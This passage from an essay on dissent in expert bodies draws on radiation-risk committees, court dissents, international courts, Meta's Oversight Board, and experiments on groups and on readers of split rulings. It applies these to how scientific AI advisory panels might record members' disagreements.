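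COMARE also looked for an upper limit on the error in the existing models. On those models, alpha particles and similar natural radiation caused about 16% of fatal childhood leukaemias and related lymphomas. They can't cause more than 100%, so the models could be too low by at most a factor of

100 / 16 ≈ 6

This argument is neat, but much of that radiation comes from radon, a natural gas. Bramhall and Busby believed that living things had adapted to natural radioactive substances but not to man-made ones, so they could have accepted the limit for radon while denying that it applied to strontium or plutonium.

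A second analysis, which was harder to dismiss, covered workers at Sellafield in England and at Mayak, a Soviet nuclear weapons plant, and people who lived along the Techa River, which Mayak had contaminated. The central estimates of their leukaemia risk for a given dose were between 0.3 and 4.8 times that of the atomic bomb survivors, and the highest upper limit was about 14 times. The Sellafield data didn't separate internal from external doses, but the Mayak and Techa River groups had received large internal doses from man-made substances, and their results ruled out a factor of several hundred.

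Some members in the minority had argued that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was 10 to 30 times as harmful as the standard models assumed. COMARE wasn't persuaded, but it asked for a review with wide consultation. In 2007 a government advisory group recommended doubling tritium's weighting, the number that converts a dose into an estimate of harm. The minority was right that the old figure was too low, but its own estimate was much too high, so a government that had adopted either side's figure in 2004 would have been wrong.

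Disputes over values can also involve disputed facts. The commission on long-term care estimated that its plan would cost more than £6 billion a year by 2051, and Dobson told the Commons that no forecast over such a long period had ever come true. Someone who favoured free care at £1 billion a year could reasonably have opposed it at £6 billion.

Nearly half of CERRIE's members thought that new findings about how radiation affects cells were enough reason for the government to consider precautions immediately. Most of the others first wanted clearer evidence of harm to health. Both groups agreed that the effects on cells were real, so they differed partly over how much evidence to require before acting, and a minister is entitled to decide that.

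Ruiz could run into the same problem if her annex argued both that tests miss dangerous capabilities and that even a 5% chance of missing one is too high. She would do better to make the two points separately. A minister can accept that a 5% chance is too high without waiting for the rest of the panel to reply, but the claim that tests miss dangerous capabilities needs an answer from the people who trust the tests.

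## Studies of dissent in courts

In American courts, the majority normally answers a dissent. One judge drafts the majority opinion, and a judge who disagrees can circulate a dissent before the court publishes anything. The judge writing for the majority often revises the draft to answer the dissenter's points, with or without mentioning them. The court then publishes both opinions together, signed and with reasons, although only the majority's has legal force.

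Courts also keep a complete record of their published dissents, including thousands that are now forgotten, so researchers can count them. But some disagreement disappears before publication. In the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and the final opinion in 36.6% of cases, usually to join the majority. Justice Byron White switched 22.5% of the time when he had first voted with the minority, but only 3.3% of the time when he had first voted with the majority. Researchers can't tell from these figures whether the justices who switched had changed their minds, won a concession or given up.

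### Why judges hold back

Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), assume that judges weigh the drawbacks of a dissent against its benefits. (Posner was a federal appeals judge at the time.) Writing a dissent takes effort, and it makes work for colleagues, who may then be less willing to join the dissenter's later opinions. But the dissenter may influence the law, gain a reputation or enjoy speaking out. A judge who disagrees may still vote with the majority if the drawbacks are greater, which the paper calls "dissent aversion".

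Their main data are 446 Supreme Court decisions from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms, and a random sample of 1,025 published appeals court decisions from 1989 to 1991.

| | Supreme Court | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a dissent | 62% (1952 to 2008) | 2.6% of all cases, 7.8% of published decisions |
| Average majority opinion without a dissent | 3,362 words | 3,354 words |
| Average majority opinion with a dissent | 4,006 words with one, 5,146 with more | 4,733 words |
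| Average later citations of the majority opinion | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Average later citations of the dissent | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Dissents with no later citation | 175 of 206 | 72 of 80 |

The citations are those by the same court, and for the Supreme Court they cover cases with a single dissenting opinion.

Part of the gap in dissent rates exists because nine justices hear a Supreme Court case and usually only three judges hear an appeal. Suppose each judge independently favours one side with probability p, and d is the willingness to dissent. The chance of at least one dissent among n judges is then

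P = d[1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If each judge independently has a 70% chance of voting for a given side, nine judges produce a dissent about one and a half times as often as three. If the judges also differ in ideology, the ratio is about two, still far below the eightfold gap between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts in published decisions. The Supreme Court also picks harder cases, but Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to dissent aversion. An appeals judge writes about 54 majority opinions a year and a justice only 8 to 10, so writing a dissent is a greater burden for the appeals judge.

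The effect of size matters for the UN's AI panel, which has 40 members. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting the whole text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The true figure would be higher, because members who have spent months talking to one another don't decide independently. Still, the lack of a recorded dissent from a group this large is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

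But a low dissent rate doesn't prove that people are holding back, as an example from the same paper illustrates. A court has five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones, and it assigns three at random to each case. A Republican appointee will sit with two Democratic appointees in

(7 × 6) / (11 × 10) ≈ 38%

of cases. If the two sides disagree 40% of the time and an outvoted judge dissents in a quarter of those disagreements, the Republican appointee dissents in 3.8% of cases. The same calculation for a Democratic appointee gives 1.8%. With three judges per case, about 8 cases in 100 have a dissent, close to the real rate for published decisions. If outvoted judges always dissented, the number would be about 32.

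However, judges who disagreed only 10% of the time and always said so would also produce 8 dissents in 100 cases. The three minority reports from the National Institutes of Health are ambiguous in the same way.

Workload helps to separate the two explanations, because a busy judge has less time to write but no obvious reason to agree more. Across the regional appeals courts, a 10% increase in cases per judge was associated with about 7% fewer dissents. The evidence that judges keep quiet to stay on good terms is weaker. Dissent was rarer in courts with fewer judges, who sit together more often, and the large Fifth Circuit's dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7% when Congress divided it in the early 1980s. But the number of judges had no significant effect once Epstein and colleagues accounted for the rise in caseload.

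All these judges have life tenure, so nobody can dismiss them for an unpopular dissent. The experts on an AI panel usually have other jobs and less security, so they would probably hold back their dissents at least as much as the judges do.

### How often later judges use a dissent

Majorities seem to respond to dissents. In the appeals courts, majority opinions were about 1,380 words (roughly 40%) longer when there was a dissent, after adjustment for the type of case and whether the court reversed the decision below, although the paper's introduction gives the effect as about 20%. Hard cases may lead to both long opinions and dissents, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. In the Supreme Court, majority opinions were about 1,000 words longer when there was a single dissent and the majority mentioned it. When the majority didn't mention it, the increase was small and statistically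 insignificant.

Courts rarely cite most dissents after they are published. The Supreme Court cited majority opinions 32 times as often as the single dissents printed with them. Appeals courts, which have to follow the majority, cited majority opinions 94 times as often as those dissents.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that published dissents may be weaker than those that judges threaten but never publish. A judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the precedents can make a strong threat to dissent, so the majority will often compromise and the dissent never appears. The dissents that are published mostly concern policy or values. If this is right, dissents can be worth allowing even if hardly anyone cites the published ones.

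An appeals judge's dissent can also help get a case into a higher court. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 1.7% of appeals court cases without a dissent and 9.0% of those with one. Epstein and colleagues didn't adjust for other reasons to take a case, such as a conflict between courts, but they note that studies that did so also link dissents to a higher chance of review. The justices' clerks record in their memos whether there was a dissent below, so even a dissent that no judge ever cites has at least one reader with some influence, which dissents on AI panels lack.

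A larger study of citations, Hinkle and Nelson's *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, is somewhat more encouraging. It examined Supreme Court dissents written between 1937 and 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, 923 of 5,795, or about 16%, later received at least one non-negative citation from a majority opinion. Dissents with more negative emotional words and more unusual words were more likely to be cited. Smelcer, in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that clarity and legal craftsmanship also helped. If an AI panel's secretariat shortens an objection to a sentence beginning "Noted concern that", it removes the emotion, the unusual words and most of the craftsmanship.

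Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1983 dissent in an abortion case from Akron, Ohio, contained 126 unusual words, compared with an average of 31. It proposed that states could restrict abortion unless the restrictions placed an undue burden on women. The Court adopted that test in 1992 in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, but O'Connor was still on the Court and co-wrote the opinion with two other justices, so nobody had to rediscover her dissent. The Court abandoned the test in 2022.

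Ruth Bader Ginsburg, quoted by the New Jersey State Bar Foundation, spoke of a tradition of "dissents becoming the law of the land". Dissents do sometimes become law, but Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* is an extreme case even among the 16%, since a majority can cite a dissent without adopting its conclusion. A dissent written today will probably never be cited with approval.

Empirical SCOTUS's *The Recent Role of Separate Opinions* (2019) found that the citations that do occur cluster in a few cases, often ones in which the Court overturns an earlier decision. Citation counts can't show whether an old dissent persuaded the new majority or whether the majority already wanted a change and looked for a respectable source.

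They also miss readers outside the courts. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had sued too late over unequal pay. In her dissent, Ginsburg asked Congress to correct the ruling, and it did so in January 2009. Congress acted within two years because Ginsburg had named both the problem and the body that could fix it. The Australian dissenters might have done the same by writing their objections as recommendations.

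### Courts that publish no dissents

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one judgment per case, with no dissents and no vote count, so readers can't tell whether a ruling was unanimous or passed by a single vote. During the negotiations that created the court in the early 1950s, the Dutch delegation suggested publishing dissents, and the other governments rejected the idea. Partly as compensation, they created the post of advocate general, whose holder gives a signed, reasoned opinion on a case before the judges decide it.

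The judges needn't follow the advocate general's opinion, and when they don't, readers have a full alternative argument from someone who studied the same case. An AI panel could copy this by asking an outside expert to publish an assessment of a disputed question before the panel settles its text, so that no member would have to dissent publicly. But the advocate general writes before the judgment and can't respond to it, and the opinion doesn't show what the outvoted judges thought.

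The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe and not the EU, lets any judge who disagrees attach a signed opinion. When a chamber hears a case, the judge elected in respect of the country being sued always sits on it, and anyone can use the published opinions to check how often that judge sides with the government. The EU court keeps judges' votes secret, which protects them from governments angered by a ruling but also makes it impossible to see whether a judge always defends a government.

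### The judicial trilemma

The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack explained this difference between courts in 2017. In their view, the designers of an international court would like it to have three things:

- **Independence.** Judges decide cases on the facts and the law.
- **Accountability.** Someone can check the judges' power, mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them.
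- **Transparency.** The public can identify how individual judges voted.

Dunoff and Pollack argue that a court can fully secure at most two of these. If a government can see how a judge voted and decide whether that judge keeps the job, the judge has a reason to please the government. The table shows how four courts have dealt with this.

| Court | Judges' terms | Published dissent | What the court gives up |
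|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | None | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Signed | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Signed | Some independence |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous and rare | Transparency |

Dunoff and Pollack based their account partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges and with officials at these courts. They claim that combining renewable terms with signed dissents puts pressure on judges, but not that judges in this position are biased.

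The trade body's experience suggests that anonymity offers limited protection. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one of its members, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, and objected to rulings he had worked on. The rulings did not attribute views to individuals, but they named the three members who heard each appeal, which was enough for the United States to single him out. The United States later blocked all new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough members to hear appeals.

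De Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, reports that the international lawyer Gleider Hernández found the trilemma too American and proposed a fourth value, the collective authority of the institution. A new court may want to appear united so that others will obey it, even if its judges have nothing to fear. The same wish could explain why a new AI panel publishes no dissents.

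Governments nominate the members of Bengio's advisory panel and can choose someone else for the next edition, so the terms are effectively renewable. In 2024 the report also printed the dissenter's name and country. Renewable terms make members accountable to their governments and named dissents make their positions transparent, a combination that by Dunoff and Pollack's argument puts independence at risk. Suppose Ruiz's government is trying to attract an AI company whose models passed the kind of test she distrusts. Ministers could respond to a signed footnote from her by nominating a colleague for the next edition, without having to punish her.

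If Ruiz expects this, she will probably file only the objections that her government likes or doesn't care about. The printed dissents will then be a biased sample of members' disagreements, with too many like Seoighe's, which he seems to have filed partly on his country's behalf. The trilemma matters less for a member who doesn't want another term, and serving on an AI panel may be more of a burden than a reward. But many experts also depend on government research funding, which serving only one term wouldn't protect.

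The EU's scientific panel has a similar problem, because the Commission both appoints its members for renewable terms and receives their advice. A single longer term would make it safer for members to sign dissents, but the panel would lose experienced members. Anonymous dissent would allow experienced members to be reappointed, though readers couldn't check the dissenter's interests, which is Dang's reason for requiring signatures.

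The law professor Suzanna Sherry prefers anonymity for a different reason. According to SCOTUSblog, she proposed that the Supreme Court abolish separate opinions and leave the remaining opinions unsigned, to reduce the justices' celebrity. Judges who know that striking language gets quoted may write for admirers instead of for their colleagues. That danger seems smaller on an AI panel, because hardly anyone has become famous for writing a note in a panel's report.

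### Unnamed minorities on Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has tried anonymous dissent. It rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts. Five members hear a standard case. Under the Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), they aim for consensus and decide by majority vote if they can't reach it. Nobody may abstain. All five approve the draft decision before the other members review it.

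The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) require a decision to include any concurring or dissenting views if the panel can't reach consensus. The Board publishes its members' names but, for their safety, doesn't disclose who heard each case. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and are automatically approved for another term if they have fulfilled their contracts. Anonymity and automatic renewal both protect members' independence, but the Board gives up most of its transparency about individual votes and much of its accountability in exchange.

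On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a deepfake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. Meta had left the video up without a label. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the majority ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection.

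The members also considered whether Meta's misinformation rules would have justified removal. The majority thought they would not, and would have required a "High Risk" AI label instead. One minority preferred a milder label. Another wanted removal because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies its labels.

The decision's summary includes all three minority views, with short reasons. The scientific AI panels have not treated any dissent this well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that in an earlier ruling on posts about transgender people, the minority view got nearly as much space as the majority's.

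But without names, readers also can't tell how each member voted across the issues. If the usual five members heard the deepfake case, the majority on misinformation had three votes and each minority had one. The member who wanted removal for misinformation may have joined the majority on hate speech or rejected its finding. If that member rejected it, more members supported removing the video than supported the official reason for removing it. Ruiz, Adler and Novak produced this kind of pattern, and labels such as "Member A" and "Member B" would let readers see it without identifying anyone.

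The Board's members also promise to keep deliberations confidential and issue only joint statements. A dissenter who thinks the decision misrepresents the minority can object to the draft, but can't publish a correction later as Metzinger did. The rulebook is even weaker on the Board's broader policy opinions, for which the lead drafter need only "aim to reflect" significant minority views. The result is therefore closer to reported disagreement than to a recorded dissent.

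### Limits of the comparison with courts

A court has to decide who wins. It can't just report that some experts consider a company liable, so a judge who disagrees has a definite ruling to dissent from. An AI panel can soften a disputed finding until nobody objects. Some of the difference between the Supreme Court's 62% and the near absence of dissent on AI panels therefore comes from the panels' vaguer texts, rather than from more agreement or more fear.

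Judges also work from the same statutes and precedents, so a later reader can usually find the exact step at which a dissenter disagreed with the majority. A computer scientist and an economist on an AI panel may not agree on what counts as evidence.

The most important difference between courts and AI panels is that courts expect the same questions to return. New parties bring similar disputes, and their lawyers are paid to search the old opinions for helpful arguments. No one has that job when an AI panel starts a new edition of its report, so a complaint like Seoighe's about human rights is easily forgotten.

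A legal dissent usually succeeds because new judges agree with it, which can take decades. Harlan's dissent could still succeed after 58 years because the constitutional clause in dispute had not changed. Users can confirm an objection to a panel's claim about AI testing much sooner, by finding a dangerous capability that the testers missed. But developers may replace the tested models within a year, so the next edition's writers would need to check the old dissents while the evidence still applies.

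## Experiments on groups that contain dissenters and on readers of split reports

Experiments can compare what happens with and without dissent, whereas court records can't show what the same judges would have decided, or what the public would have thought, if nobody had dissented. Psychologists have put dissenters into some small groups but not others, and political scientists have told some readers, but not others, that judges or scientists were split. Many of the groups consist of students, and the reports given to readers are often only a sentence or two long, so the results apply only roughly to an AI panel.

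### Groups that hold the answer without knowing it

A panel should know more than any one of its members, because each brings evidence that the others lack. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups use such evidence, with a task now called a hidden profile. All the members share some of the evidence and each also has some that nobody else has. What each member starts with favours the wrong option, so the group can identify the best one only by pooling what its members know. When every member had all the evidence, 83% of the groups chose the best option, compared with 18% when each member had only part of it.

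Later researchers have replicated this result many times. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than fully informed groups.

Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to help. They gave some four-person groups evidence that should have split them two against two between two wrong options. These groups found the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose evidence all pointed to the same wrong option. But giving people conflicting evidence doesn't reliably make them prefer different options, so some of the groups meant to be split may not have disagreed.

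Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking people what they preferred before sorting them into groups. In the study, 447 students in Munich acted as three-person committees choosing a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, and candidate C was the best.

| | Candidate C | Each of the other three |
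|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| What one member saw | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

Every member saw all of C's bad points, while most of C's good points were divided among the three members. The reverse was true for the other candidates. In a trial run, 87% of students with the full list chose C, but only 11% of those with one member's sheet did. After studying their sheets, the participants stated a preference and handed them back, so they had to argue from memory.

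| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three want the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one wants C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| No hidden profile: everyone has all the evidence | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Nobody in the second row's groups started with the right answer, yet these groups did better because they talked more. Groups with any disagreement spent about 26 minutes on the discussion and brought up 71% of the evidence, while the united groups spent 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One united group stopped after its members found that they all liked the same candidate, without mentioning any evidence.

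So a dissenter can be wrong and still be useful. If Ruiz is mistaken about testing, her colleagues may still learn by arguing with her that Adler knows of a safeguard that failed and Novak knows why. The amount of disagreement also made almost no difference. Groups with a single dissenter chose C 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members wanted different candidates chose C 43% of the time.

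The evidence that wrong dissenters help is weak, though. The difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and it wouldn't have been if one more united group had chosen C. The evidence that having someone who wants C helps is much stronger, but that result is less surprising. The few people who preferred C after reading a misleading sheet may also have been unusually careful readers, which would have helped their groups in other ways. Even with such a person, 38% of the groups got it wrong.

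Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also told the participants that one candidate was clearly the best and that they could win a music voucher for identifying that candidate. Nobody can assure an AI panel that its members have enough information between them to find the right answer.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

A chair whose panel agrees too easily could ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the others favour. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews of older research which found that assigned critics improve group decisions. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, however, has long argued that they are a poor substitute for people who really disagree.

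*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a case about compensation and learned that two others in the group, like her, favoured a low amount. Another member, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. When B disagreed, some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had prepared all the arguments, and B's were identical in both versions, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about B.

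Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced the devil's advocate seemed mainly to have thought of more reasons for what they already believed. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded participants' solutions. They compared the sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who was known to hold the assigned view, and one who was known to reject it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate who held the assigned view. Apparently the assignment itself makes people take an argument less seriously.

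Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. If that's right, suspecting that a dissenter has strategic motives could do similar damage. Colleagues who think Ruiz is speaking for her government or a company may treat her objection as a performance and use the time to improve their own arguments. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments had an employer to please.

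The older reviews don't contradict Nemeth, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a real one. Nemeth's participants also read arguments alone instead of discussing them with the person who held them. This difference partly helps when applying the results to expert panels. Members of Bengio's advisory panel do much of their work by commenting on drafts, and a member who reads a colleague's written objection before the text is final is in much the same position as Nemeth's participants.

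*Minority dissent and team innovation* (De Dreu and West, 2001) found that working teams with more minority dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in decisions. The study relied on people's ratings of their own teams, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Still, the result is discouraging for a panel whose members can comment but have no say in decisions.

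### How long a jury listens to its minority

A lone objector also changes what other people dare to say. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had just given it. They did this much less often when one other person disagreed with the majority, even if that person's answer was also wrong. Nemeth, talking to Behavioral Scientist, describes this as liberating because a majority's power lies in its unanimity. By dissenting, Ruiz may therefore make it easier for Adler to raise a different doubt.

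Whether a group keeps listening to dissenters depends on its decision rule. The best-known test is in *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington. They showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve, drawn from people called for jury service in Massachusetts. To reach a verdict, some juries needed all twelve votes, some needed ten and some needed eight.

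The voting rule affected the discussion more than the verdicts. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for about 138 minutes on average, compared with 103 minutes for juries that needed ten votes and 75 minutes for those that needed eight. Juries that didn't need unanimity tended to stop soon after they had enough votes. Their holdouts also spoke less, and their larger factions pushed harder for a verdict, since they could win without answering every objection.

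Like the eight-vote rule, a dissent annex lets a panel finish without winning over its last members, as the parking hypothesis predicts. But an outvoted juror can't attach a dissent to the verdict, whereas Ruiz's threat to write an annex may persuade the chair to keep discussing the disagreement.

These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them includes a written objection filed after the text is final. The pilot committees had to be unanimous, and Nemeth's participants saw the opposing arguments while they were still thinking. Dissent helped when people heard it early and had to deal with it. An annex can bring the same benefit only if the majority knows in advance that it is coming. The National Academies' old rule allowed for this, because the dissent went to reviewers along with the draft.

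This wouldn't be hard to test directly. Experimenters could repeat the pilot task and let some committees decide by majority, with a written dissent from anyone who disagreed. The annex would have done no harm to the discussion if those committees talked for 26 minutes, but the chair would have been better off without it if they talked for only 15.

### Readers who learn that scientists disagree

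Panel members can question Ruiz, but most readers of the report know only that she dissented. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans were told about scientists' agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it, regardless of their socioeconomic background. Support was highest among those who heard nothing about the scientific debate.

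Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume scientists almost all agree unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, a panel that prints one dissent will win less public support for its finding than a panel that doesn't mention disagreement, however large its majority. This is probably the best experimental argument for a single text. But the lower support isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reader who assumed that everyone agreed and then learns that some experts don't has good reason to be a little less sure.

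People don't assume near-total agreement everywhere, either. In recent surveys in six European countries, people's average guesses about the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused climate change ranged from 65% to 71%, when the true figure is about 97%. Reporting the true figure can therefore lower support among readers who assumed that all scientists agree and raise it among readers who assumed 65%.

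Stating the number of dissenters might at least stop readers from overrating a small minority. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* "False balance" means giving two sides equal space when nearly all the experts are on one side. Koehler showed each of 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four economic statements.

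| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

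Everyone saw the percentages. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who didn't. Koehler then asked how much the panel agreed. One of the questions was how likely two economists picked at random would be to share an opinion, which has a correct answer. For the carbon tax it is

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 87%

The two comments made the economists seem more divided on the first two statements, where they largely agreed, and made little difference on the other two. Participants who had read the comments were also less likely to think the agreement on the first two was enough to guide government policy. These readers were wrong, because the questions were about the panel and the comments didn't change the table in front of them. The effects were modest, but they appeared even though Koehler had made them as easy as possible to avoid.

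The economist who wrote the dissenting comment about taxis objected that efficiency isn't the same as welfare, but added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." Anyone who took this in would have learned that the dissenter half agreed with the majority. Koehler reports the two high-consensus statements together, so we can't tell how readers of this comment alone reacted. But it's quite likely that many of them noticed little more than that there was a dissent.

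Statements of consensus have worked better in other research. *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, from Northwestern University, describes experiments in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change when a statement emphasised the broad agreement among climate experts. This is compatible with Koehler's finding, because the Northwestern experiments compared having such a statement with not having one, while all of Koehler's readers saw the numbers and some also saw the comments. Stating the size of the minority seems to help, but not enough to cancel the effect of reading its comments.

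An AI panel that prints a dissent should therefore say how many members share it. The 2024 page of differing views under Bengio's name attributed the dissent to one country, Ireland, but readers had to look up the size of the advisory panel to learn that it had 32 members.

### Readers who learn that judges disagree

Judges have long had the same worry. Chief Justice Earl Warren worked hard for a unanimous ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* because he feared that a divided Court would encourage resistance. Experiments on courts support this fear less than experiments on science do.

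Early results differed. In 2005 Gibson, Caldeira and Spence tested an imaginary case about Florida's ballots from the 2000 election and found that whether judges had split along party lines made little difference. Four years later Zink, Spriggs and Scott gave students at one Californian university invented rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, and found that unanimity raised support. They also varied whether the Court had followed precedent, so the two effects are hard to separate.

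In *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, Salamone (2011) had a nationally representative sample of 600 Americans read short invented US Supreme Court rulings on same-sex unions, whether employers may read messages on company phones, and whether people must try mediation before suing over a contract. Only the vote varied, and it was unanimous, eight to one, five to four, or not given. Respondents who disagreed with the ruling then said whether they accepted it as final or wanted someone to challenge it. The table shows acceptance among people who had opposed the Court's position beforehand.

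| Ruling | No vote count | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | 28% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Messages on company phones | 32% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
| Contract disputes | 29% | 46% | 46% | 38% |

The justices' vote split made no difference to people with firm opinions about same-sex unions. In a contract case, where few people had strong views, a large majority made them more likely to accept the ruling, and a single dissent didn't reduce that effect. In a case about company phones, opponents of the ruling accepted it most often when the vote was five to four. Salamone attributes this to opponents seeing that somebody on the Court had taken their arguments seriously.

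Only the two 46% figures in the bottom row differ significantly from the figure without a vote count. Salamone made 36 such comparisons, covering agreement and acceptance among supporters and opponents, and found three significant differences. Chance alone would produce about two. One of the three made so little sense that he suspected a false positive. His case for the benefit of dissent is interesting, but the evidence is fairly thin. It rests on a second analysis, which reweighted the groups to make them more alike. He published the same conclusion in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* in 2014.

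Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, tested the idea in Norway, whose Supreme Court has published its dissents since 1863. In late 2016, 1,085 people read about three imaginary rulings and said how acceptable they were. The rulings were presented with no vote count, as unanimous, or as decided by three votes to two.

In a case about whether children could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents, learning of the three-to-two split raised acceptance by 9 percentage points compared with hearing nothing about the vote. The increase was about 4 points in each of the other two cases, one about company phones and one about quarrels between neighbours, but neither increase was statistically significant. Learning of the dissent didn't reduce acceptance in any of the three cases, and its effect was about the same for people who liked the ruling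 and people who didn't.

Bentsen, however, compared readers who were told of a dissent with readers who heard nothing about the vote. Unanimity also raised acceptance of the asylum ruling, by 5 points, and the difference between that and the 9 points for dissent is probably within the margin of error. So the experiment is better evidence that dissent does no harm than that it raises acceptance more than unanimity does. Like Salamone, Bentsen thinks that dissent makes a decision look fair, but asked people only whether they found the decision acceptable, not whether they thought the judges had listened to both sides.

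The two studies also disagree about when dissent helps. Salamone found a benefit for opponents on a moderately controversial issue and none on the most controversial one. Bentsen found a benefit for everybody on the most controversial issue and no clear effect on company phones, the subject on which Salamone's argument depends. Americans and Norwegians may differ, or same-sex unions in America may have been more settled in people's minds than asylum in Norway. One of the results may also be due to chance.

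More recent work hasn't restored the case for unanimity. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) reports three experiments based on real material from the US Supreme Court and argues that consensus has only a limited benefit for the Court's legitimacy.

### Why dissent costs scientists more than judges

A court's ruling stands whatever the vote was, so readers may reasonably ask whether the judges considered both sides, and a dissent suggests that they did. Readers of a scientific report mostly want to know whether the finding is true, and a dissent is evidence that it might not be. An AI panel's dissent annex is more like a dissent from a scientific report, although a panel that also recommends policy can benefit from looking fair.

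The experimenters also measured different things. Koehler asked people how far the experts agreed, Aklin and Urpelainen asked about support for a policy, and Salamone and Bentsen asked whether people would accept a decision. Someone might easily become less certain about a finding but more willing to accept a decision based on it. Readers of the court cases saw only a vote, without the dissenting judges' reasons, while Koehler's readers also saw an argument from each side. The court results might have been different if people had read a good dissent.

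Trust in the court also matters. Among Norwegians who opposed the asylum ruling, those with the highest regard for the Supreme Court were far more accepting of the decision than those with the lowest. In America, Salamone found no effect of a split vote when the ruling came from a lower court. A new AI panel has no reputation comparable to a supreme court's.

A printed dissent may also reach the public through journalists. In a study of newspaper coverage of real rulings, Salamone found that dissent on the Supreme Court made front-page coverage in the *New York Times* more likely, after controlling for other signs of a case's importance. Narrower majorities also attracted more critical editorials. However, courts have journalists who cover them full-time, and the one dissent on Bengio's panel went almost unnoticed.

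### AI experts, and the page on which a dissent appears

Research on disagreement about AI has looked more at the experts than at their readers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people may fail to control. Many experts, particularly the less worried ones, didn't know some of the basic arguments about safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. This complicates the advice to state the size of a minority. A count doesn't distinguish experts who have studied an argument and rejected it from those who have never come across it, so readers need written reasons to tell them apart.

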